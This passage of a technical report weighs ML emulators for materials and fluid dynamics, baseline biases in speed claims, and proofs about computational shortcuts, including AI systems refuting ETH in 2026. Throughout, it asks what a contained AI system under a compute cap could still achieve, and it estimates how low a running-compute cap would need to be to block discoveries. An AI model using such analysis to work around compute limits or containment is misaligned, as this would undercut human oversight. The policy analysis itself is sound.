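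This happened because most of the training examples had atoms close to their resting positions. The potentials underestimated how steeply the energy rises as an atom moves away from that position. The consequences can be serious because the rate at which ions hop over an energy barrier depends exponentially on its height. If the true barrier is 0.5 eV and the potential makes it 0.4 eV, ions at room temperature will appear to move almost 50 times too fast, and a researcher might mistake a poor battery material for an excellent one.

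Softening was easy to correct because the errors were all in the same direction. Deng and colleagues found that further training on a single extra data point could largely fix it. Barroso-Luque and colleagues report that the more varied examples in OMat24 also correct it. A small allowance for DFT calculations could therefore be very valuable to a contained system, if it can identify which arrangements to check.

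Other failures need more than a single correction. When Hänseroth and Dreßler used early versions of their potentials far outside the training data, some atoms attracted each other at distances where real atoms strongly repel. The researchers fixed this by switching to a known repulsion formula at very short distances. Users who need reliable results for one material commonly run a few hundred to a few thousand new DFT calculations on it and continue training the potential on those.

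### From stable crystals to useful materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME project had found 2.2 million new crystal structures that were stable compared with those already known. About 380,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared them with one another. The researchers used neural networks to pick promising candidates, checked them with DFT, and trained the networks on the results before the next round. By the end, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the candidates picked using full structures, up from less than 6% at the start. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions describe real compounds.

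The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's results in 2024. They thought the method had promise, but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the proposed compounds were minor variations on known ones, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that few people could use. They also argued that GNoME's finds should be called compounds rather than materials, because a material should have some demonstrated use.

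Part of their criticism is that GNoME's DFT calculations describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. In a real crystal, two similar elements often share the same positions at random, so several "new" ordered structures may correspond to one disordered compound that chemists already know. A stable compound may also be impossible to make if the ingredients form something else first. Even if a network agreed with DFT about every GNoME crystal, that wouldn't establish whether the crystals are new compounds or can be made.

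Judging whether a stable compound is useful takes further predictions, which may be less accurate than those of stability. Carvalho and colleagues examined 73 materials with measured band gaps of 1.0 to 1.5 eV, the best range for a simple solar cell. Their corrected PBE gaps put only 31 of them in that range. A search that relied on these predictions would have discarded the other 42 before anyone tried to make them.

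## Fluids: how large are the savings against the best ordinary solver?

Emulators of proteins and materials often replace calculations that are too slow for routine use. But in fluid dynamics, computational scientists have spent decades finding faster ways to solve the equations, so an emulator's savings depend heavily on which solver its developers compare it with.

### Why turbulence takes so much computation

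Fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations. How hard these are to solve depends largely on the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν

Here U is a typical speed, L is the size of the object or channel, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The Reynolds number is the ratio of the effects of inertia, which keeps the fluid moving, to those of viscosity, which evens out differences in speed. Flow is smooth at low Reynolds numbers and turbulent at high ones. In turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones until viscosity damps them out.

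In the standard theory of turbulence, the smallest eddies have a size of about L/Re^(3/4), where L is the size of the largest eddies and Re is the Reynolds number. A brute-force simulation needs cells about that small, or roughly Re^(3/4) cells in each direction and Re^(9/4) in all. The time step must shrink with the cells, so the total computation grows as Re³. A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number therefore takes about 180 times as many cells and 1,000 times as much computation. *Machine learning accelerated computational fluid dynamics* (Kochkov, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft wing two metres from front to back, whose smallest eddies are about a millionth of a metre across. Filling a two-metre cube with cells of that size would take 8 × 10¹⁸ cells, while state-of-the-art simulations for engine design use 10 million to 100 million.

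Engineers can use so few cells because they coarse-grain. In *large-eddy simulation*, the computer follows the large eddies and uses a formula to estimate the effect of the small ones. A method called RANS needs even less computation because it solves only for the average flow.

Because the computation required grows as the cube of the Reynolds number (Re), a thousandfold saving lets a given computer reach a Reynolds number only ten times higher. Many tests of emulators use two-dimensional flows, which are much easier to simulate because their smallest eddies shrink only as 1/√Re.

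### Replacing the solver or correcting it

A *neural operator* replaces the solver. It learns to turn one function into another, such as the flow now into the flow a second later, or the shape of a car into the pressure over its surface. The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, use a version whose layers have roughly this form:

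g_new = g + σ(F⁻¹(R · F(g)) + W · g)

Here g is a set of values at each grid point. F splits these into waves of different lengths, R keeps the longest waves and mixes them using learned weights, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into grid values. W is another set of learned weights, applied to each point separately, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The waves carry information across the whole flow at once, so a few layers can replace hundreds of small time steps.

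Kochkov and colleagues added a neural network to an ordinary solver. The solver stores the average velocity in each cell, but it must estimate the velocity at the cell's edges to calculate how much momentum passes to neighbouring cells. Ordinary solvers use a fixed formula for this estimate, which works badly when the cells are larger than the smallest eddies. In *learned interpolation*, the network sets the formula's weights according to the nearby flow. The rest of the solver stays the same, so it still conserves momentum. A simpler variant, *learned correction*, runs the coarse solver for one step and then adds a network's estimate of the error.

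The team trained its network on simulations with 2,048 × 2,048 cells and ran it on a 64 × 64 grid. The network was as accurate as the ordinary solver on a grid about ten times finer in each direction, and ran about 80 times faster. It also worked on a flow at four times the Reynolds number of its training data. Networks that replaced the whole solver generalised poorly.

Much of the 80-fold speed-up came from the hardware. A grid ten times coarser, with its longer time steps, needs a thousandth as many cell updates. But each update took 150 times as much arithmetic, so the total number of operations fell only about sevenfold. The remaining factor of 12 came from using a TPU, which performs a neural network's operations much faster than an ordinary solver's.

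### How McGreivy and Hakim tested the claims

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research on solving fluid-related equations with machine learning, leaving out weather, climate and large-eddy simulation. They searched the publications of researchers known to work on the subject and every article that cited either of two key papers, stopping in April 2023. Of 358 candidate articles, 82 used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with an ordinary solver's. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the ordinary solver, four reported losing to it, and two had similar or mixed results.

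They then checked whether each winning article had made a fair comparison, using two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any solver gets faster on a coarser grid, so without this rule a method could appear to be far faster than itself.
2. Compare with an efficient solver for the problem in question.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two more may have, and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Choosing the most efficient solver takes judgement, so McGreivy and Hakim asked each article's authors to point out mistakes, and changed seven entries after the replies. When they were unsure, they gave articles the benefit of the doubt.

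They repeated the comparison with a stronger solver for ten of the articles, mostly highly cited ones, and the table shows six of these. DeepONet is another kind of neural operator, the advection equation describes a pattern carried along by a flow, and Burgers' equation is a simple model of shock waves.

| Method and problem | Original result | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
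| Physics-informed neural operator, 2D flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Learned interpolation, 2D turbulence | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Learned discretisation, 1D Burgers' equation | 4–8 times fewer grid values | 2–4 times fewer |
| DeepONet, 1D advection equation | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, 1D Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |

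In the other four cases, the network turned out to be between 4 and 1,000 times slower than the ordinary solver.

The learned-interpolation result changed because Kochkov and colleagues had used a finite-volume solver, which stores one average per cell. A *pseudo-spectral* solver represents the flow as a sum of waves and is very efficient for smooth flow in a box whose opposite sides join up. On a GPU, it ran more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume solver. Members of the original team found a similar speedup on a TPU.

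Kochkov and colleagues chose a finite-volume solver because such solvers can handle walls and irregular shapes much more easily. The replications mostly used simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where ordinary methods work best, so learned corrections might do better on harder shapes. The evidence for this is modest so far. *Improving CFD simulations by local machine-learned correction* (2023) reports that, for flow along a channel, a corrected solver took about 300 seconds to reach the accuracy that the uncorrected one reached in about 1,000.

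McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Some articles gave speeds for only some equations, or compared their method with a strong solver in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim's other statistical test involves physics-informed neural networks, which are trained until their output satisfies the equations. Researchers generally know that these are much slower than ordinary solvers. Only 8% of 60 articles on them gave the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to beat ordinary solvers. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because an article counted among the 76 only if it reported a speed comparison. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence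 of bias, not proof. They suggest that funders set shared challenges like the CASP protein contest, which would make it harder for researchers to choose a weak solver for comparison.

### How a thousandfold speed-up became sevenfold

The speedup measured for the Fourier neural operator depends heavily on whether it is compared with a solver at equal accuracy. The paper that introduced it reported that the network took 0.005 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid, while a pseudo-spectral solver took 2.2 seconds. The network was therefore 440 times faster, which the abstract rounded up to as much as three orders of magnitude.

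The solver suited the problem, but its answer was much more accurate than the network's. McGreivy and Hakim asked how quickly an ordinary solver could produce an answer only as accurate as the network's. They used a *discontinuous Galerkin* method, which stores a curved surface in each cell instead of a single average. A grid of 7 × 7 cells with eight numbers per cell was enough, so the method described the flow with 392 numbers instead of 65,536. The network was only seven times faster than this solver, and it ran on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

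A network that is seven times faster per run may still be slower overall once the time spent on data and training is included. In the original paper's main application, including that time had already cut the network's advantage from 440-fold to about 1.5-fold. If the network were only seven times faster per run there too, the solver's total time would fall by a factor of about 60, and training the network might take longer than solving every case directly.

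### Newer comparisons

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *FD-Bench*, which compared networks with a pseudo-spectral solver run on several grids. They concluded that the answer to whether networks can replace ordinary solvers "may be yes". On Burgers' equation, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was 10 to 48 times faster. On most tests it was also more accurate than the solver on coarse grids. A Fourier neural operator that took longer time steps ran several hundred times faster than the solver, with only slightly larger errors.

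Running the solver on coarser grids makes the comparison fairer, but the solver still may not have been as fast as it could be, for two reasons. Burgers' equation produces sharp fronts when viscosity is low, and McGreivy and Hakim recommend a different type of solver for these. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the published algorithm imposes a viscous limit on the time step, even though it handles viscosity with an implicit method that is stable without one. On fine grids at low Reynolds numbers, this limit can make the solver take more steps than it needs.

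Huang and Stuart chose a solver well suited to each of three problems, ran the solvers and the networks at several levels of accuracy, and measured both operations and running time. They did not count the computation used for data and training, which favours the networks. The table gives their results at low to moderate accuracy.

| Problem | Operations at similar error | Time at similar error |
|---|---|---|
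| Water seeping through rock | Solver needs far fewer | Network slightly faster on a CPU, and about ten times faster again on a GPU |
| 2D turbulent flow | No clear difference | Network about ten times faster |
| Air pressure on a car | Network needs fewer than the solver on its finest grid, but more than on its coarsest | Network faster |

In the turbulent flow, the network takes one step where the solver takes hundreds, but each network step requires so much more arithmetic that the totals are similar. The network finishes sooner because a chip can do most of the arithmetic within a step in parallel, whereas the solver's steps must run one after another. A system under a cap on total operations would therefore have little reason to use the network for this flow. The network could still be very useful if the system had fixed hardware and a deadline.

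The solvers outperformed the networks at high accuracy on all three problems. In the rock problem, the network's error fell from 0.92% with 1,000 training examples to 0.49% with 8,000. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in error would take about 2,000 times as many examples, and the improvement was already slowing. The solver can achieve the same reduction with about 66 times as much computation. Making the network larger also brought diminishing returns.

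For the car, the network predicted the surface pressure with an average error of 12–13.5%. OpenFOAM, a standard engineering program, took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach 12%, though the two errors were measured against different reference simulations. The network saves work by predicting only the pressure on the surface, while OpenFOAM has to calculate the airflow all around the car.

Very large speed-ups still appear when the ordinary method is slow. *Neural Operator Splitting for Fluid Dynamics in Complex Geometry* (2026) reports that networks were about 1,000 times faster per step at comparable error. But the baseline was a Monte Carlo solver, which typically needs 100 times as many random samples to reduce its error tenfold. The comparison follows McGreivy and Hakim's first rule, which is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, but probably not their second,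 which is to compare against an efficient numerical method.

### Predicting the averages of a turbulent flow

Many users of turbulence simulations need only a flow's averages and variability, which chaos affects far less than the flow's details. They ordinarily compute these statistics by running an ensemble of simulations from slightly different starting states.

Deterministic neural operators are a poor substitute for those simulations. In *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids*, Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues (2024) found that these networks give almost the same answer for every starting state, close to the average flow. Trained networks barely respond to tiny differences in the starting state, so training for low squared error pushes their predictions towards the average. Deterministic weather forecasts blur for much the same reason.

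Their own emulator, GenCFD, uses the starting state to guide how it turns random noise into many possible flows, much as BioEmu generates protein structures. The team tested it on the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard three-dimensional flow that starts smooth and becomes turbulent. GenCFD's error in the spread of velocities was 5–6%, compared with 81–100% for three deterministic networks, where 100% means predicting essentially no spread. One of the three had the same architecture as GenCFD, so most of the improvement must come from the way GenCFD learns and generates flows. GenCFD's advantage in predicting the mean was much smaller, with errors of 15–28% compared with 21–40% for the best deterministic network.

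GenCFD produces a flow in about half a second to four seconds on one GPU. The solvers that generated its training data took from ten seconds to 20 minutes on GPUs, and hours on ordinary processors. Simulating the slowest GPU case, a turbulent jet from a nozzle, 1,000 times would take two weeks, while GenCFD could produce 1,000 samples in about an hour.

These comparisons were not made at equal accuracy, because the solvers ran at full resolution. The fastest solver took about ten seconds with 128 cells in each direction. Halving the resolution would cut that to roughly 0.6 seconds, about the same as GenCFD. The coarser simulations might give worse statistics, but without a test at equal accuracy it is hard to say how much of GenCFD's advantage would remain. GenCFD's lead over deterministic networks is much better established than its lead over ordinary solvers.

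### When an emulator pays

An emulator is most useful to someone with many similar questions who can accept an error of a few percent or more. Huang and Stuart give the example of a digital wind tunnel, which car designers could use repeatedly to compare shapes. The designers would still need to run full simulations of the best candidates, because some of the emulator's errors are much larger than the average. The network's worst prediction was for a relatively tall car with strong pressure changes over its bonnet.

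The emulator also has to be used on problems similar to those it was trained on. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on flows at a tenth of the speed of sound had a relative error of 20% at that speed and 76% at the speed of sound. A little extra training data can sometimes reduce the error. When Molinaro and colleagues changed the range of starting states, GenCFD's error in the distribution of velocities roughly doubled, but training on 300 more examples brought it back down.

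When accuracy matters, a network can supply a first guess for an ordinary solver to refine. The solver controls the final error, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the answer less accurate. This approach suits a system under a compute cap, as long as it keeps enough compute to run the solver.

Large pretrained models, such as Poseidon and Walrus, learn from many kinds of flow at once. This could spread the compute used in training over far more uses and reduce the need for a new emulator for each family of problems. But Wang and colleagues' survey of existing benchmarks found no comparison with ordinary solvers in the work that introduced Poseidon. A model that outperforms other networks on many flows could still be slower than a good solver on each one.

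## How firm are the proofs that there is no shortcut?

A fast emulator or solver proves that a shortcut exists. To prove that a problem has no shortcut, mathematicians must rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. They have done this for some specially constructed problems and a few natural ones. For most processes that people want to predict, the argument that no shortcut exists depends on conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one such conjecture that researchers had relied on for decades.

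### What counts as a shortcut

Wolfram proposed in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) that many physical systems are computationally irreducible. Informally, this means that the only way to find such a system's state after n steps is to carry out all n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye explain in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) why the claim, stated this way, is too vague to prove or disprove.

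A program can answer any single question quickly if it already contains the answer and only has to print it. A definition of "no shortcut" must therefore cover an infinite series of questions, such as what the nth row of a cellular automaton is for every n.

Counting steps is also unreliable. A standard theorem about Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers, shows that a programmer can cut the number of steps to a tenth or a thousandth by making each step do more. Something similar works for cellular automata, because the colours of N neighbouring cells after N steps depend on only 3N cells of the starting row. A computer can store the result for every possible block of 3N cells and then jump N steps at a time. Jumps of 10 steps need a table of about a billion entries, and jumps of 20 need about 10¹⁸. A useful definition has to ignore small speedups like these.

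A program can also avoid producing the automaton's true intermediate rows without skipping any work. For example, it might compute n slightly altered rows and correct only the last one.

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition deals with these problems. Let f(n) be the nth answer, and let T(n) be the time that the most efficient program takes to list f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). Then f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must produce a series of intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, from which a second program can recover each f(i) in a time of at most about

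T(i) / i

This is the average time per step of the simulation, so the intermediate results have to be close to the true ones. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if f is irreducible in this sense, no program can find f(n) faster than the simulation.

It is much harder to show that a particular system meets the definition. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) lists Rule 110 only as a candidate, because nobody had rigorously proved it irreducible in this sense.

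### A rule with a formula and a rule without one

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the colour at position x after t steps is

C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

when t + x is even, where 1 means black and 0 means white. When t + x is odd, the cell is white. C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from t. The formula works because each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and Rule 90 adds neighbours in the same way but records only whether the result is odd or even. The coefficients for t = 5 are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, so the cells at those positions are black, black, white, white, black and black.

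There is no need to calculate C(t, k) when t is large, because it is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in t. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which contains seven 1s, so the millionth row has 2⁷ = 128 black cells. One of them is 48,576 places to the right of the centre, where k is 524,288, or 2¹⁹. Checking this means comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, while a simulation would take about 10¹² cell updates.

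The shortcut also works for other starting rows. After 2ᵐ steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 2ᵐ places to its left and right was black at the start. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so applying this rule seven times, once for each power, gives the row after a million steps.

Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Nobody knows a comparable formula for it. In 2019 Wolfram offered a $10,000 prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of its central column takes at least about n steps of work. Rule 30's irreducibility remains a conjecture, and the pattern's disorder is poor evidence for it, because Rule 90 also produces random-looking patterns from a random starting row and yet has an exact shortcut.

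### Problems that provably take longer

The firmest general result is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which proves that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a computer can calculate some functions in n² log² n steps, where n is the length of the input, but no method can calculate them in n² steps.

The proof constructs a problem of this kind using a program D, which reads the text of another program, n characters long. D runs that program on its own text for n² steps and then gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can always agree with D, because D, given that program's text, would run it to the end and contradict it. D takes somewhat more than n² steps because running another program involves bookkeeping.

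This proof needs no unproved assumptions, but it uses a problem constructed solely so that no fast program can solve it. The theorem seldom helps prove that problems people already care about are hard. One exception is chess on boards of any size, where working out who can win from a given position provably takes exponential time. Nobody has proved anything comparable for the travelling-salesman problem.

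In *The Slowdown Theorem*, Gorard uses the same trick to argue that some physical systems are irreducible. He imagines a system containing a computer that runs a fast predictor of the whole system and then does something other than what was predicted. The predictor must be wrong, so at least one system of this kind has no fast, correct predictor. This tells us little about a protein or a storm, since neither contains a computer programmed to contradict predictions. Gorard also defines reducibility using a single fixed input, for which a program could just print the answer, but his proof needs the predictor to work for every input.

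### Rule 110 and parallel processors

Mathematicians have proved more about Rule 110 than about Rule 30. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting Rule 110, which means finding the colour of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row, is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's size. A P-complete problem is at least as hard to speed up with parallel processors as any other problem in P.

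The proof shows how to encode any ordinary computation in a starting row so that Rule 110 carries it out with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. If many processors could predict t steps of Rule 110 in time that grew only as a power of log t, they could solve every problem in P similarly fast. Most researchers think this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NC, but nobody has proved it.

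Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves room for large savings. Suppose t is a billion. A parallel method whose time grew as (log₂ t)² would need about 900 rounds, and the conjecture rules out any method of that kind that works for all starting rows. It does not rule out one whose time grows as √t, which would need about 32,000 rounds instead of a billion.

Neary and Woods's encoding, combined with the time hierarchy theorem, also proves without relying on a conjecture that Rule 110 has no general shortcut as fast as Rule 90's. The time Rule 90's shortcut takes depends mainly on the number of digits in t. If Rule 110 had a shortcut that fast for every starting row, it could be used to speed up any long computation by more than the theorem allows. Rule 110 might still have a shortcut that fast for particular starting rows, such as a single black cell, or a slower one that works for every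 row.

### Many steps or slow steps

Even where nobody can skip steps, the number of steps does not determine how long they take. A time-lock puzzle called LCS35 shows the difference. The cryptographer Ron Rivest published it in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and intended it to take about 35 years. It asks for

2^(2^t) mod n

where t is 79,685,186,856,218 and n is the product of two secret prime numbers, with more than 600 digits. The obvious method is to start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a million computers cannot share the work by each doing a different stretch of it.

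Rivest assumed that a computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings per second, and that speeds would rise about 65-fold by 2034. The Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in April 2019, after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. The processor must have averaged around 720,000 squarings per second, nearly four times the speed Rivest expected for 2034. Another team, using a chip it had configured for fast squaring, was then close to finishing after two months, at a rate of about 15 million squarings per second.

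Fabrot and the other team did every squaring, but used better code and hardware to do each one faster. Part of the arithmetic within a squaring can also run in parallel. Fabrot needed only one processor, so a cap on the number of chips would not have stopped him.

The need for 80 trillion squarings is itself a conjecture. Rivest knew the two primes, p and q, so he could replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). He then needed only a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who factorised n could do the same, and nobody has proved that factorising is hard.

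### Irreducible rules with predictable features

Most users don't need an exact state, and an irreducible system may still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features in 2004. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, using this procedure:

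1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Give each possible block a coarse value, with some different blocks sharing the same value.
3. Run the original rule for N steps on every combination of three neighbouring blocks.
4. Check whether the middle block's new coarse value depends only on the three old coarse values. If so, those values follow a cellular automaton rule of their own.

A successful coarse rule is exact. Coarse-graining the starting row and running the coarse rule for t steps gives the same result as running the original rule for N × t steps and then coarse-graining.

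Researchers managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including Rule 110. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. The researchers could not tell whether coarse-graining these rules is impossible or whether their computers had been too slow to search larger blocks.

Their clearest success is with Rule 146, which produces complex and apparently random patterns. They grouped cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. The coarse values then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 has a simple formula, in which a coarse cell is black after t steps only if it and the t coarse cells on either side all started black.

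The formula is always right, but it leaves out every structure narrower than three cells. If each cell in the starting row is black with probability one half, a coarse cell has a 1 in 512 chance of being black after one coarse step and a 1 in 32,768 chance after two. The coarse model therefore almost always predicts white, while the original pattern remains complicated.

For Rule 110, the predictable version is even less informative. Rule 110 never produces the block white-black-white-black-white, so the block can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave this block one coarse value and every other block the other, so the first value disappears permanently after one coarse step. The more detailed versions they found save very little. With blocks of 11 cells, they eliminated only 463 of the 2,048 possible states.

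Israeli and Goldenfeld explain that coarse-graining can remove two kinds of detail. Some details don't affect the automaton's later behaviour, but removing only these leaves a rule as complex as the original. To get a simpler rule, they had to remove details that affect later patterns but never affect the coarse values.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) argues that a coarse description becomes almost certain to exist as the blocks get larger, though it may not be useful. This work refutes the idea that irreducible systems are unpredictable in every respect, but an emulator can succeed only if the predictable features are the ones its users need, as many are in weather forecasting.

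### The exponential time hypothesis

The most influential conjecture about shortcuts for search problems is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. If it is true, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, meaning 2 raised to a power that falls below any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables, as n grows.

Subexponential methods can still be far too slow to use. For n = 10,000, a running time of 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰¹ steps. A running time of 2^√n is subexponential but still about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for n³. The new algorithms' running times are much closer to exponential than 2^√n is.

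Several conjectures limit how quickly a computer can solve satisfiability problems with n variables. A k-SAT problem has k variables in each condition.

| Conjecture | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | A method for 3-SAT whose time grows as a power of n | Open |
| Satisfiability hypothesis | A 3-SAT method taking 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero | Open |
| ETH | A subexponential method for 3-SAT | Refuted |
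| Strong ETH | A method taking 2^((1−ε)n) steps, with the same ε above zero for every k | Refuted |

No one has proved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft about the reasons for believing such conjectures. One reason is that many people have tried and failed to find faster methods, which the draft calls "not mathematical evidence". In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the same blog, Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as strong ETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

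Ten years later, two AI systems independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of one algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions as well as determining whether one exists, and both results have computer-checked proofs. Simpler versions soon followed. In *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), the consultant John D. Cook describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas.

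*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm turns a formula into K tables, with a string of bits shared between each pair. The number of solutions is a sum over every way of filling in the shared strings, where each term is the product of the matching table entries. The algorithm rewrites this sum as simpler sums that are added or subtracted, each of which the computer can evaluate in a convenient order. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process.

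Each extra level of this process squares K but divides the exponent for each shared bit by √2. Ten levels multiply log K by 1,024 and divide the exponent by only 32. The exponent therefore falls as 1/√(log K), which is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm.

### Why the new algorithms are impractical

Because the improvement is so slow, the algorithms help only with extremely large formulas. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before the proved running time of Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the original version needs about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. He reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, his improved estimate is that the number of variables must reach 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

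OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

Better engineering probably won't fix this. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's gives an advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. His proof uses a simplified estimate of running time and does not cover methods that combine the tables in more complicated ways, but he argues that even those would need another new idea. An AI system under a compute cap gains nothing in practice from the algorithms found so far.

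### Which hardness results lost support

The refutation matters more for the many theorems that assume ETH or strong ETH. For example, finding k mutual friends among n people by trying every group takes roughly nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better. Strong ETH implied that no method could find the *edit distance* between two long texts of n characters each, the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, in substantially less than n² steps. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that such conclusions could still be true, but they now need other support.

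Some of these proofs have turned out to be false. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithms give subexponential methods for several other problems, including *independent set*, the problem of finding a large group of people in a network who are all strangers to one another. However, they don't seem to help with related problems in which the group must be connected, because describing a connected group of n people takes about n log n variables, and the extra log n outweighs the saving.

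The result also weakens one version of Wolfram's claim about branching processes. A nondeterministic Turing machine can have several possible moves at each step, and an ordinary computer can imitate it by following every branch. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proves that there is always a subexponential method for finding out whether any branch succeeds. The computer therefore never has to follow them all, although the saving is again far too small to be useful.

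Much of the theory survives with slightly weaker conclusions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For the travelling-salesman problem with n points on a flat map, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to √n. The older hypothesis implies only that it must grow faster than n^0.49 or any other power below n^0.5. For 10,000 points, √n is 100 and n^0.49 is about 91, so the practical difference is small.

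But the satisfiability hypothesis is also unproved, and researchers already discuss what could replace it if it fails. Even if the hypothesis holds, it is too weak to restore the edit-distance result, because it allows satisfiability to be solved in 2^(0.9n) steps.

P versus NP remains open because the new algorithms are still far from polynomial time. They don't even give subexponential methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, because translating such a problem into 3-SAT can turn n variables into n² or more, which cancels the speedup. Fortnow explains that this is why the algorithms don't speed up the general travelling-salesman problem, whose best exact methods still take about 2ⁿ steps. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own.

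AI has also strengthened the case for some claims of hardness. The mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October include a proof of the *unique games conjecture*, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. One consequence concerns the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. A simple method always finds a set at most twice the smallest size. The proof implies that guaranteeing a set at most 1.99 times the smallest size is NP-hard. Approximation is one of the main ways around hard problems, so this limits shortcuts more directly than many results about exact answers do. Like other NP-hardness results, it rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP.

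The search for Anthropic's algorithm probably took little computation. The model produced 14 million output tokens, or pieces of text. At 10¹³ operations per token, a deliberately high guess, that is 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could do this in under three hours at full speed, if the model fitted in their memory. This figure leaves out the model's training and any failed attempts, but a cap on running AI systems would probably have to be very low to prevent discoveries of this kind.

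## How quickly do better algorithms weaken a fixed cap?

The AI systems that refuted the exponential time hypothesis found algorithms too slow to use. Ordinary improvements in how developers design and train neural networks matter much more for a compute cap, because they let a training run of a permitted size produce a better model. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by two-thirds in a year, progress is threefold, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can reach a capability that required 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier.

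Estimates of how quickly algorithms become more efficient vary widely. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, cites a range of a factor of 3 to 60 a year in *The Closing Window*. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

### Why the estimates differ

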